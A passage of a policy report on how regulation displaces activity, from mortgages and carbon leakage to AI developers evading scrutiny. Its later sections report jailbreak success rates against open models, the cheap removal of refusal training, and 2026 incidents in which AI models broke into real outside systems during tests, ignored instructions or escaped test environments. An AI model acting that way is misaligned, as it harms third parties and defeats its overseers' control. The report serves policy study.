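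Sarto and Wang (2023) point to another cause, the long fall in interest rates. Banks fund loans with cheap deposits. If market rates are 6 percent and deposits cost 2 percent, a bank has a four-point advantage over a lender that borrows in the market. If market rates fall to 1 percent, the advantage is at most one point unless banks charge depositors.

Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, but banks did not regain their lost share of mortgage lending. *Nonbank Mortgage Companies* (2026), a report by the US Congress's watchdog agency, GAO, found that nonbanks made 76 percent of the loans in federally backed securities in 2024, up from 51 percent in 2014. This is some evidence against interest rates as the main cause, although a bank that has closed branches and dismissed its loan officers can't quickly return to mortgage lending. Experts also told GAO that banks had not historically dominated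 mortgage lending and that their share was unusually high just after the crisis. Part of the shift was therefore a return to normal, and any estimate that starts in 2008 will exaggerate the change.

The Liquidity Coverage Ratio, a rule for large banks, also helped shadow banks grow. It requires large banks to hold assets they could sell quickly in a crisis, and it favours securities made from government-insured mortgages. Demand from banks raised the price of these securities, so shadow banks could sell their loans for more. Gete and Reher (2020), in *Mortgage Securitization and Shadow Bank Lending*, find that shadow banks responded by loosening their lending standards and making more of these loans. Gete and Reher attribute 22 percent of shadow banks' growth in market share from 2013 to 2015 to this effect. The rule therefore encouraged riskier lending outside the large banks, though it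 also raised homeownership.

Other kinds of lending moved too. In 2011, an accounting change made American banks bring more than $600 billion of loans, mostly consumer credit, back onto their balance sheets, and the banks tightened their lending. In a study that Seru describes, applications for loans from online peer-to-peer lenders rose by 25 percent in the counties whose banks were most affected. The evidence for corporate lending is harder to interpret. Shadow banks' share of the funding for syndicated loans, which groups of lenders make jointly to companies, rose from about 20 percent in 1992 to 70 percent in 2014. Rules written after 2008 can't be the main cause of a trend that began in 1992, although the same research found that shadow banks stepped in most where banks needed more capital.

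### The risk that moved with the mortgages

Nonbank mortgage companies are supervised, though less than banks. Each needs a licence in every state where it operates, and state officials can examine its books at any time. But no federal regulator comprehensively oversees their financial safety, and by October 2025 only 15 states had adopted all or part of the model safety standards or comparable ones. Two federal bodies that support the mortgage market also monitor the companies, but one of them, the Federal Housing Finance Agency, had no written procedure for checking whether the companies' reported figures were reliable.

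The main danger is that a large servicer runs out of cash. When borrowers stop paying, servicers often have to keep paying investors from their own funds. FSOC counts six nonbanks that each serviced more than $450 billion of federally backed loans. If monthly payments come to 0.5 percent of the balance and a tenth of borrowers stop paying, a company of that size has to find about $225 million a month. Banks that need cash can borrow from the Federal Reserve, but nonbanks rely on short-term credit lines, which lenders may cancel just when the nonbanks need them. Several nonbanks could fail together because they have similar businesses and often the same creditors.

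Many nonbank mortgage companies are already fragile. About 35 percent of the more than 550 nonbanks that report to the federal mortgage agencies had high levels of debt, and only about 30 percent of nonbanks were profitable when demand for mortgages fell in 2022 and 2023.

But the risk that borrowers will default mostly stayed where it was, because federal agencies or federally backed companies guarantee most of these loans whether a bank or a nonbank makes them. The added danger is mainly in servicing, and nobody knows how large it is, because the sector has not been through a long housing slump since it grew to its present size. The shift has also had some benefit, since nonbanks made over 70 percent of mortgages to Black and Hispanic borrowers in 2024, some of whom might otherwise have had no loan.

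The displaced business is also concentrated. The ten largest servicers of federally backed loans have handled about 60 percent of the total since 2014, but the number of nonbanks among them has risen from four to seven. Sinnock (2026), in *Top 5 players' Ginnie MSR domination drives specialization*, reports that the two leading servicers of loans guaranteed by Ginnie Mae, a government corporation, are private companies, which generally disclose less than listed ones. Still, their small number would make them easier to supervise if Congress decided to.

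### Carbon leakage

*Carbon leakage* occurs when one country's limits on its emissions cause emissions to rise elsewhere. The leakage rate is the increase abroad divided by the reduction at home. If a carbon price cuts European emissions by 100 tonnes and raises emissions elsewhere by 27, the rate is 27 percent, and world emissions still fall by 73 tonnes.

That is also about the average forecast. *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems* (Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola, 2026) reviewed 25 modelling studies with usable estimates and found a mean leakage rate of 27 percent, with a range from minus 8 to 90 percent. A negative rate means emissions also fell abroad.

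Studies of actual outcomes have often found less movement. The EU's Emissions Trading System, launched in 2005, requires about 14,000 power stations and industrial facilities to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Small facilities are exempt, so some multinationals with European operations own regulated plants and others don't. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues used this difference to study 1,122 companies, 261 of them regulated, from 2007 to 2014. If the regulated companies had moved production out of Europe, Europe's share of their emissions should have fallen faster than at the other companies. It did not, and the results rule out a leakage rate above 14 percent.

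The regulated companies also reduced their emissions outside Europe. A simple model shows how this can happen. Let *P* be a company's overall cost per unit, γ the ease with which it can swap European production for foreign production, and η the strength of its customers' response to higher prices. A carbon price raises *P*. The company then makes more of each unit abroad, in proportion to *P*^γ, but sells fewer units, in proportion to *P*^(−η). Multiplying the two gives

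foreign emissions ∝ *P*^(γ − η)

If *P* rises by 2 percent, foreign emissions rise by about 4 percent when γ is 3 and η is 1, and fall by about 4 percent when γ is 1 and η is 3. A company that develops a cleaner process for its European plants and then installs it everywhere will also cut emissions abroad.

Tracking emissions within companies misses an important way they could move between companies, such as a European steelmaker losing sales to an unrelated Asian one. But other researchers looked at trade and found no sign that the European system had increased net imports, in value or in carbon content.

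Some evidence points the other way. One study of the Kyoto Protocol, under which some countries accepted limits on their emissions, found that commitment reduced a country's exports by 14 percent and raised the carbon content of its imports by 8 percent. Chen and colleagues conclude that investment did shift abroad under the European emissions trading system and China's regional pilots, but that findings on trade and on shifts within companies are mixed. The effect seems to have been narrow in Germany. Clean Energy Wire's *Little evidence of investment leakage due to EU emissions trade* describes research, based on confidential central bank records, that found no causal increase in investment outside the EU for the vast majority of regulated companies active abroad.

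Forecasts and observed outcomes differ partly because they measure different things. Some forecasts include an effect on fuel prices. If Europe burns less coal, coal becomes cheaper and other countries burn more. Studies of individual companies can't detect this effect. Europe also gave many free permits to industries that seemed likely to leave, and permits were cheap for much of the period, so the low leakage found up to 2014 is weak evidence of what would happen at a high price. World Commerce Review's *The EU must stop carbon leakage at the border* makes this objection and notes that the price has since risen.

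Companies' own warnings may have contributed to the high expectations. In a survey of about 800 European manufacturers, regulated firms were more likely than others to say they would consider shrinking their European operations in response to future carbon pricing. Yet regulated French manufacturers cut their emissions by 8 to 12 percent relative to unregulated ones, without reducing employment or value added. The survey answers may have been sincere, since they concerned future prices, but they did not reliably predict how companies responded to the prices they faced.

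### Old batteries and lead in Mexico

A *pollution haven* is a country that attracts dirty industries because its environmental rules are weaker. The World Bank concluded in 2020 that strict rules had not led to large relocations of this kind. *North-South Displacement Effects of Environmental Regulation* (Tanaka, Teshima and Verhoogen, 2021) found a clear exception in car battery recycling, which releases lead dust. Lead harms children's brains and is linked to low birthweight.

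In January 2009 the United States cut its limit for lead in the air from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic metre, while Mexico's stayed at 1.5. Lead levels fell near the American plants that had exceeded the new limit, most of which recycled batteries. Exports of used batteries to Mexico began to climb just as the limit took effect and had quadrupled by 2014. Output at Mexican recycling plants grew much faster than in related metal industries.

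The three economists then compared babies whose mothers lived within two miles of the Mexican plants with babies whose mothers lived two to four miles away. In public hospitals that serve mainly poor families, the share of babies with low birthweight rose by about 5 percentage points near the plants, from a base of about 12 percent. They write in a VoxEU column that birth certificates confirmed the result, and that babies of better-off mothers in other hospitals showed no such harm.

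The link between the rule and the exports is about as firm as this kind of evidence gets, because the change was sudden and large and affected one identifiable industry. The link to birthweight is strong but slightly less certain. If poorer families moved closer to the plants as the plants expanded, perhaps for work or cheaper housing, birthweights there could fall for reasons other than lead. The evidence also comes from only one industry, which the economists chose partly because its data were unusually good. They expect the same effect in other industries, but that is still a prediction.

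Unlike the harm from carbon emissions, the harm from battery recycling depends on where it happens, and this difference matters for AI risk. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever a factory emits it, so leakage below 100 percent still reduces total damage. Recycling a battery under a limit ten times looser can do more harm than recycling it at home, so even a partial shift could cancel the gain from stricter rules at home.

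### What made the shifts large or small

Mobility explains much of the difference. A truck can carry used batteries across the border in a day, and a mortgage company needs little more than licences, software and a line of credit, but a cement kiln has to stay where it is. One study of the German data on foreign investment found that the increase came from a small group of firms with relatively little capital equipment, which could probably move more easily. Electricity is even more mobile. When some American states capped emissions from their power stations, utilities could buy power over existing lines from states with no cap, and researchers found leakage by this route.

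How easily regulated activity moves can depend on finance as well as geography. *Beyond the Balance Sheet Model of Banking* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2018) found that shadow banks, which lack deposits, replaced traditional banks in making loans they could easily sell but struggled to compete for loans they would have to keep.

Whether a rule drives a firm abroad depends on how its cost compares with the cost of moving. Suppose replacing a kiln with one abroad costs €200 million, and the new kiln lasts 20 years. A carbon bill of €2 million a year comes to €40 million over that time, so the owner stays. At €30 million a year, it comes to €600 million, and moving looks attractive. Interest would change these figures but not the comparison. The early European carbon price was closer to the first case, and the tenfold cut in the American lead limit was closer to the second. A small rise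 in a modest cost may therefore move no activity, but a further rise of the same size can move a great deal once the total nears the cost of moving. This is one way accumulating rules could matter even if each is cheap.

Displacement also requires a less regulated place for the activity to move to. In the models that Chen and colleagues reviewed, extending climate policy to another 10 percent of the world's emissions lowered the leakage rate by nearly 5 percentage points. One model estimated that leakage through trade competition would drop from 28 to 3 percent if China joined Europe's efforts.

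Finally, displaced activity needs customers. Mexican recyclers had a market for their lead, and shadow banks could sell their loans into the same federally guaranteed securities that banks used. The securities market gave the government some control over lenders it did not otherwise regulate. Ginnie Mae has no express power to regulate mortgage companies, but it can decide who uses its guarantee, and in 2022 it updated its financial requirements to include a risk-based capital ratio for nonbanks. A lender that refuses to meet these requirements loses access to the guarantee.

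### Rules on production and rules on sale

Some rules apply where a company makes a product, and others where it sells it. The American lead limit applied to production, so a recycler in Mexico could ignore it and still sell lead to American battery makers. Europe's carbon price originally applied to production too. A foreign steelmaker paid nothing for its emissions, so it could charge European builders less than a European steelmaker whose other costs were the same.

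A rule on what can be sold in a country removes the advantage of moving production abroad. If a country bans the sale of toys with lead paint, a toymaker can't avoid the ban by moving its factory overseas, because imported toys must pass the same test. It can escape only by giving up the country's customers. The GDPR worked this way, so app developers could not avoid it by leaving Europe.

Bank capital rules apply to a kind of institution, so they fit neither description. A borrower could get nearly the same mortgage in the same town from a nonbank lender. Such a rule is especially easy to escape when customers don't care who provides the product. Federal consumer protection law, by contrast, covers mortgages from both banks and nonbanks, so switching lenders doesn't avoid it.

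A large market can regulate producers in other countries by setting conditions for selling to its customers. Suppose a foreign manufacturer earns $50 million a year in a large market and $5 million in a small one, and a safety rule would cost $8 million a year to follow. If the large market imposes the rule, the manufacturer will comply and keep $42 million, but if the small market imposes it, the manufacturer will leave. The threat of losing the large market's customers is enough to enforce the rule without inspectors or courts in the manufacturer's country.

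The effect can spread further if the manufacturer finds it cheaper to build everything to the strictest standard, as with divergent state laws. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls this the "Brussels effect", after the EU, whose standards companies often adopt worldwide.

Governments can also make a rule on production work more like a rule on sale. Since 2026 the EU has been phasing in a charge on imports of cement, steel and some other goods, based on the carbon emitted in making them. Foreign steel sold in Europe then bears a similar carbon cost to European steel. In the modelling studies, measures of this kind lowered leakage by about 9 percentage points. But the charge doesn't help European producers that compete in other markets, and a foreign company could send its cleanest steel to Europe and sell the rest elsewhere without changing its total emissions.

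Rules on what can be sold work best when an inspector can find the hazard in the product. A laboratory can test a toy for lead paint, but an ingot of recycled lead looks the same whether or not the plant that made it poisoned its neighbours. To enforce a standard for the plant, the importing country needs access to the plant or a trustworthy local inspector.

The EU AI Act mainly regulates the sale of AI systems, so developers cannot avoid it just by training a model abroad. But Europe has little leverage over a developer that does not want European customers. Dangers that arise before release, such as the theft of a model during training, are also hard to detect by inspecting the finished product, just as it is hard to tell from a lead ingot how much dust was released in making it.

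## Which AI developers escape scrutiny and what risk they carry

If rules displace AI development, the work may go to foreign laboratories, to developers below the legal thresholds, or to people who alter open-weight models. It may also stay inside a frontier company that uses a powerful system privately before or instead of releasing it. These groups differ greatly in who can watch them, how capable their systems are, and what they do to prevent misuse.

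### Chinese open-weight models

Concern about foreign laboratories is mostly about Chinese companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek, which let anyone download their models. This makes the models themselves easier to examine than most American ones. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation simply downloaded the model from a public website and ran it on its own servers. (The center's parent agency, NIST, now lists it as the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence*.)

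It is much harder to see how people use the downloaded copies. A company that hosts its own model can keep logs and ban a customer who tries to attack a hospital, but it can do neither for a copy on someone else's server. A joint congressional report from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) finds that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. It also warns that their behaviour can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may miss.

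The companies do face regulation. Since August 2023, China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* have applied to companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. A service that could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register with the authorities, and 302 services had done so by the end of 2024. An accompanying technical standard calls for a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of questions it should not answer. Separate rules, in force since September 2025, require labels on AI-generated content.

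These rules are stricter than the American state laws in that Chinese officials can check a service before its launch. But much of what they check is political speech, and the *Interim Measures* exempt models that a company does not offer to the public in China. They also don't cover copies that people download and run in other countries. Chinese officials may know a good deal about how Z.ai works, but they have no obligation to share it with people abroad whom a dangerous model might harm.

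### How far the open models trail the frontier

Evaluators often express the gap as a lag, the time between the release of a closed model and that of an open one that performs about as well. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in December 2025.

Britain's AI Security Institute measured open-weight models' lag in hacking ability in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, then had the model attack simulated company networks. One attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

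| Open model | Evaluator and measure | Comparable closed model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, overall ability | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI, hacking ability | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI, simulated networks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
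| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI, overall ability | Frontier trend | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |

Chinese models' lag behind the American frontier varies by subject and model, but most estimates are between four and eight months. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports Mozilla's estimate of four months. Epoch AI, a research group, calculated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average since 2023. The gap has narrowed at least in hacking, where UK AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

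When the frontier moves quickly, though, a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. In April 2026, two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that UK AISI had seen. Moonshot released Kimi K3 three months later. UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it better than GLM-5.2 but well below the newest American models. The most serious kind of attack lets an attacker run any code. In a test with 41 real software flaws, the strongest models developed such attacks for an average of 20 flaws, and Kimi K3 developed them for none.

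Kimi K3 also got through the 32-step network attack in only one of ten attempts. But an attacker can usually try again. If each attempt had an independent one-in-ten chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once 65 percent of the time. Low prices make repetition easier. By UK AISI's estimate, a full run at this kind of attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. (Real attacks are harder than these, because the simulated network had no defenders and an intentional way in.)

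Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came much closer to the frontier in August. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular saw it complete 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best the firm had recorded from an openly available model. Anthropic researchers were more alarmed. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compares it with Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a commercial reason to emphasise the danger, but CAISI also rated GLM-5.3's hacking ability highly. Both Irregular and Anthropic describe a model that can do what Kimi K3 mostly could not a month earlier.

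The lag limits how long rules on frontier developers can keep a dangerous ability out of general circulation. If those rules lead every covered company to block help with a certain kind of attack, but an open model can give the same help four months later, the rules have delayed general access by four months. Defenders can use this time. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to trusted defenders, who found more than 10,000 weaknesses in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. Slower development at covered companies could shorten the lag if open developers kept their pace.

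### What is known about their safeguards

Open models have safeguards when they are released. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers used published ways to get around refusals. But it never refused when CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step and did not state a malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison, though less often than other Chinese models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive tasks either.

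These tests probably understate how easy misuse is. A developer can't filter requests to a downloaded copy or fix its weaknesses, so the main remaining safeguard is the model's training to refuse, which UK AISI says is often easy to reverse for anyone who has the weights. CAISI therefore treats its results as a lower bound on the ease of misuse. Access to the weights also has benefits. A hospital can run a model without sending patient records to another company, and researchers can study the model's internals.

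Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai delayed the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its security controls. ChinaTechNews.com's *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026) adds that only trusted partners could use the model in the meantime. Z.ai evidently recognised the danger, but the extra work doesn't seem to have achieved much. In simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues, simple techniques defeated GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

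Weak safety practice also appears outside China. The AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from technology, grades AI companies on their policies and conduct. In December 2025, it gave Anthropic and OpenAI a C+ and Google DeepMind a C. The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek got a D, as did Meta and xAI, two very large American companies. The index relies heavily on what companies publish or tell the graders, so some of the low grades may reflect a lack of disclosure more than careless practice. Outsiders can't easily tell which is the case, and this is itself a failure of scrutiny.

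### Developers below the thresholds

A developer can be close to the frontier and still fall below the thresholds legislators have set. CAISI puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue at $105 million and says it has doubled every year since 2022. At that rate, it would first exceed $500 million a year in 2028. Until then, even a state law that clearly applied to Z.ai would not impose its fullest duties on it.

Z.ai might not cross the computing threshold either. A common estimate of training computation is 6*ND*, where *N* is the number of parameters the model uses for each word or word fragment and *D* is the number of fragments it trains on. Many recent models use only a small part of their parameters at a time. A model that used 40 billion parameters per fragment and trained on 30 trillion fragments would take about 7 × 10^24 operations to train, which is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 and about a fourteenth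 of the states' threshold of 10^26.

Developers can catch up at even lower cost through distillation, which means training a model to imitate a stronger one. The House Committee on Homeland Security argues that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted from American models. But distillation is better suited to following the leading models than to overtaking them.

Z.ai gets outside scrutiny whatever its legal position. Its shares have traded in Hong Kong since January 2026, and government testers examine its main releases. Smaller developers get far less attention. UK AISI chose to test GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro because they seemed likely to lead the open models in hacking ability. That is a sensible use of a limited testing budget, but it leaves weaker models unexamined. A ten-person company that trains a narrow protein-design model may be unknown to regulators,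 evaluators and journalists.

Little is known about how dangerous such companies are. Most can't afford to train general-purpose models near the frontier, and a small company with a few large customers may take more care than a big one racing its competitors. The risk would be greater with specialised models, where a modest amount of computation might produce a dangerous ability, and with small firms that start from someone else's large open model.

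### People who alter open models

Downstream developers can make a model more dangerous by improving its abilities or by weakening its safety features. Williams and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular purpose, weakened a model's safety training even though the users did not intend it. A company that fine-tuned an open model on its own repair manuals could end up with one that is better at answering engineers but also less likely to refuse a request for help with a weapon.

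Deliberately removing a model's refusals is cheap. *BadLlama*, a study that Williams and colleagues also cite, undid the safety training of one of Meta's older models for less than $200. The group can therefore use models at least as capable as the best open one, which is perhaps four to eight months behind the leading models, and each person decides which safeguards to keep.

Nobody has a list of the developers who modify existing AI models. Williams and colleagues describe a large and growing population worldwide, ranging from individuals to big corporations. If these developers publish an altered model on a popular website, the site's staff and users can inspect it, but if they keep it on a private server, the first sign of trouble may be an attack, and the victim may never learn which model the attacker used. They are also mostly unregulated. European guidance makes some modifiers responsible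 as providers, but the threshold is a third of the original model's training computation, far more than $200 of fine-tuning uses.

Of the four groups, this one best fits the critics' description because it faces little scrutiny and has fairly capable systems with optional safeguards. But its members depend on others to release strong models first, so a single new release by Z.ai would help them much more than a rule that drove ten small firms out of business.

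### Systems inside frontier companies

The most advanced models are often ones that frontier companies have not released. CAISI's tests give an idea of how far ahead of public models they can be. On a benchmark for building attacks from known software flaws, Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was letting only selected partners use, scored 57.2 percent. GPT-5.5, which was on general release, scored 40.7 percent, and the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 percent. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, the best publicly available model in the comparison, was therefore almost as large as the gap between GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2.

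Outsiders knew about Mythos Preview because Anthropic announced it and let government staff test it. A company doesn't have to do either for a model it uses only to write its own code or train the next model. Its employees can see what the model does and may talk to journalists, as some at OpenAI and Anthropic did in November. Illinois will learn something from the regular summaries of internal risk it requires, but the company writes them. The EU's rules apply mainly to models placed on the market, so a model used only internally may fall outside them altogether.

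Internal users may also work without some of the safeguards applied to customers. When CAISI measured the American models' abilities, it used versions with the outer layer of safeguards, such as request filters, switched off. Researchers inside the companies have good reason to do the same, since a model that refuses to discuss attacks is of little use for studying them. Safety then depends on how well the company isolates and monitors its own systems.

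Regulation could directly increase this kind of work. Suppose a law requires government approval before release, and approval takes 60 days. A company ready to release a model on 1 March must wait until 30 April, and for those two months its staff can use the model for research while hardly anyone outside sees what it does. The company hasn't moved or broken any rule. A law that applied before internal use, as the SAFE AI Act would, wouldn't create this incentive, though it would cost the company more.

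### Whether rules have moved any AI development

Companies have delayed or withheld AI products in Europe. Apple brought Apple Intelligence to European iPhones about five months after American ones, and blamed EU competition rules that apply to large platforms. In 2024, Meta withheld the Llama 3.2 models that could interpret images, complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. Both decisions came before the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect, and they affected where people could use the products but not where engineers built them.

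Examples of research relocating are much harder to find. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the draft AI Act. He withdrew the remark within days, and OpenAI has since opened offices in Dublin, Paris and Munich. OpenAI and Anthropic are also still headquartered in San Francisco, almost a year after California's frontier law took effect. Most European manufacturers that warned carbon prices would drive them away also stayed.

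That is weak evidence that nothing has moved. A sales office is little indication of where a company trains its models, and a founder who chose Texas over Paris at the start would leave no record of a move. The best-documented relocation resulted from export controls rather than safety law. The Business Times reported in November 2026 that Chinese developers had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centers because they couldn't freely import them.

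*To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) examines why organisations abandon AI systems or never build them. Chappidi and Singh reviewed academic papers, journalism and industry reports, and sorted the reasons into six categories: ethical concerns, objections from the people affected, technical problems, the organisation's own priorities, shortages of money or skill, and legal concerns. The last category includes "regulatory flight", an idea from earlier literature, in which an organisation chooses not to develop a technology in a region because the rules there are stricter.

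Chappidi and Singh then looked at real cases, using a survey of practitioners and a public database of AI controversies. Of 2,109 entries in the database, 91 involved an abandoned system, and in 77 of these the organisation had already put the system into use. Such data are poorly suited to detecting regulatory flight, because a project that moved abroad at the planning stage would rarely cause a public controversy, and a record that a company dropped a system doesn't show whether someone rebuilt it elsewhere. The study does establish that organisations abandon AI systems for many reasons besides regulation, so a project that ends shortly after a new law may have run out of money, data or customers.

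AI developers abroad can grow for reasons other than displacement by Western regulation. Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Z.ai in 2019, and the company began releasing its GLM models in March 2021, a month before the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The House Committee on Homeland Security describes the open release of Chinese models as a deliberate strategy backed by state policy and capital. Chinese developers would have grown without any Western safety law. Such a law could have helped them grow faster, but showing this would require knowing how fast they would have grown without it.

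The strongest case for displacement is about which models people use. DeepLearning.AI's newsletter *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 a day after the US government restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, and argues that such restrictions make open models more attractive. The restrictions can't have caused the release, because training a model takes months. But they gave Anthropic's customers a reason to try a model that no government could switch off, and Anthropic could no longer monitor any work they moved to a downloaded copy.

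Nobody has measured how many customers did this, and there were other reasons to switch. According to the newsletter, developers could get similar coding ability for as little as a quarter of the price. The House committee attributes the spread of Chinese models to cost, customization and performance close to the frontier. If price explains most of the shift, repealing safety rules would reverse little of it, because the cost of complying with the frontier laws is only a small part of the price. An abrupt suspension, however, might well matter more to a customer than a small difference in price.

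### The incidents of 2026 and the detection problem

Most of the serious incidents that became public in 2026 came from the most closely watched companies. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic described four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Someone had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet, and the models discounted evidence that the systems were real. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered other companies' systems during tests.

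This counts against the argument that danger lies with developers nobody watches, because the companies with the most staff, money and published safety policies still lost control of their systems. Their models are more capable than most, and they run more of them, so each mistake can do more damage. Several of the incidents also happened during testing, one of the parts of their work that outsiders see least. Classifying a whole company as highly scrutinized would miss this variation within it.

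Most of the cases are public because the companies published or confirmed them. A developer that kept no logs, or didn't disclose its incidents, would have a better public record. In the summer, security researchers outside the big American laboratories also reported a test-environment escape involving Kimi K3. Irregular separately found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions. So Chinese models have some of the same faults, and outsiders who looked for them found them without waiting for the developers to report them.

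Scrutiny therefore affects the number of known incidents as well as the number that occur. Suppose a developer has *N* incidents in a year, and outsiders have an independent chance *s* of learning about each one. The expected number of reports is *sN*, and the chance of no reports is (1 − *s*)^*N*. A closely watched company with 40 incidents and *s* = 50 percent will produce about 20 reports. An obscure developer with the same number of incidents and *s* = 2 percent will produce 0.8 reports on average, and has a 45 percent chance of producing none.

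A clean record is still some evidence that a developer has few incidents. Suppose someone thinks the obscure developer is equally likely to have 40 incidents a year or 4. With 4, the chance of no reports is 92 percent. After a year without reports, the probability of the worse case falls from 50 to about 33 percent. If outsiders could detect half of all incidents, a year without reports would almost completely rule out the worse case, since the chance of missing all 40 would be less than one in a trillion.

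Poor detection gives little support to critics of regulation either. It explains why an unwatched developer might have many incidents and no reports, but it doesn't show that the developer has had any incidents. Critics who treat both reports and the absence of reports as signs of danger are no longer relying on evidence.

Some harms are also visible whatever the developer discloses. If an open model had helped someone black out a city, the public would know about the blackout, even if investigators never identified the model. So the absence of a disaster on that scale is better evidence than the absence of reports of smaller harms, which are easier to miss, even at a famous company. Information Age reported that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June 2026, but the government did not hear about it until September.

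A fair comparison would also need to account for how many tasks each developer's systems perform. Twenty incidents in a billion tasks is a lower rate than one incident in a million, and neither the companies nor the open-model community publishes the figures needed to calculate these rates. Testing every model under the same conditions avoids some of these problems, because the result doesn't depend on who chooses to report. Judging by such tests, the leading Chinese open models are less capable than the American frontier models and considerably easier to misuse. But the tests can't measure how often people misuse them, or how carefully any company handles the models it keeps for internal use.

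## The safety case for several layers of rules

Every way of checking on an AI developer misses something. Standardised tests don't show how a company handles its internal models, and incident reports depend on the company noticing and disclosing the incident. Defenders of overlapping rules argue that if each check misses different dangers, several together will catch far more than the best one alone.

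### Defence in depth

Engineers call this approach *defence in depth*. A nuclear power station, for example, has equipment that rarely fails, instruments that detect failures, and emergency plans in case the operators can't control them. The psychologist James Reason pictured such layers as slices of Swiss cheese. Each slice has holes, and an accident normally happens only when the holes in all the slices line up.

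If each layer misses 20 percent of dangers, independently of the others, two layers together miss 4 percent and three miss 0.8 percent. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten independent safety techniques that each fail a tenth of the time will all fail at once only one time in ten billion. But if they always fail in the same circumstances, all ten fail a tenth of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

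Real layers usually fall somewhere between these cases. Suppose that 5 percent of the time a shared cause defeats every layer, perhaps because they all rely on the same false information from the company. Otherwise each layer independently misses 20 percent. If *c* is the chance of the shared cause and *q* the chance that a layer otherwise misses a danger, *n* layers miss

*c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*n*

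| Layers | Missed, no shared cause | Missed, 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 24% |
| 2 | 4% | 8.8% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| 4 | 0.16% | 5.2% |

With the shared cause, no number of layers can bring the misses below 5 percent. Adding a fourth layer lowers them from 5.8 to 5.2 percent, but halving the rate of the shared cause would lower them to 3.3 percent with just three. The value of another layer therefore depends mostly on whether it fails for different reasons than the existing layers.

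Shared causes of failure are easy to overlook. In 1982 a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over the Indian Ocean and lost all four engines, which restarted only after the plane had descended out of the cloud. Downer (2009) writes in *When Failure is an Option* that the industry had thought a four-engine failure so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat any sign of one as an instrument fault. In 1996 the guidance computer on Europe's Ariane 5 rocket shut down because its software produced a number too big for the system to handle. The backup computer was identical and shut down too, and the rocket broke up.

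Dung and Mai compared seven techniques for making AI systems safe with seven conditions in which such techniques might fail, and tentatively concluded that many of the techniques could fail under the same conditions. One condition is that developers won't accept the drawback of safety, which is often lower performance. The analysis is theoretical and doesn't cover legal duties, but commercial pressure could weaken several of them at once.

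Using AI to check AI may also cause several layers of checks to fail together. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites research on many pairs of models, which found that errors became more correlated as models became more capable and that models acting as judges favoured models similar to themselves. If a developer uses one AI system to assess a new model and an outside evaluator uses a similar system to check the assessment, both may overlook the same flaw.

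### Which AI duties are separate layers

The same test can show which AI rules add protection. The laws and proposals contain six kinds of duty, and each can fail in its own ways.

| Duty | What it can catch | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's risk assessment | Dangers the staff recognise | Staff are rushed, or nobody thinks of the danger |
| Outside evaluation | Dangers the company missed or played down | The evaluator has too little access or repeats the company's tests |
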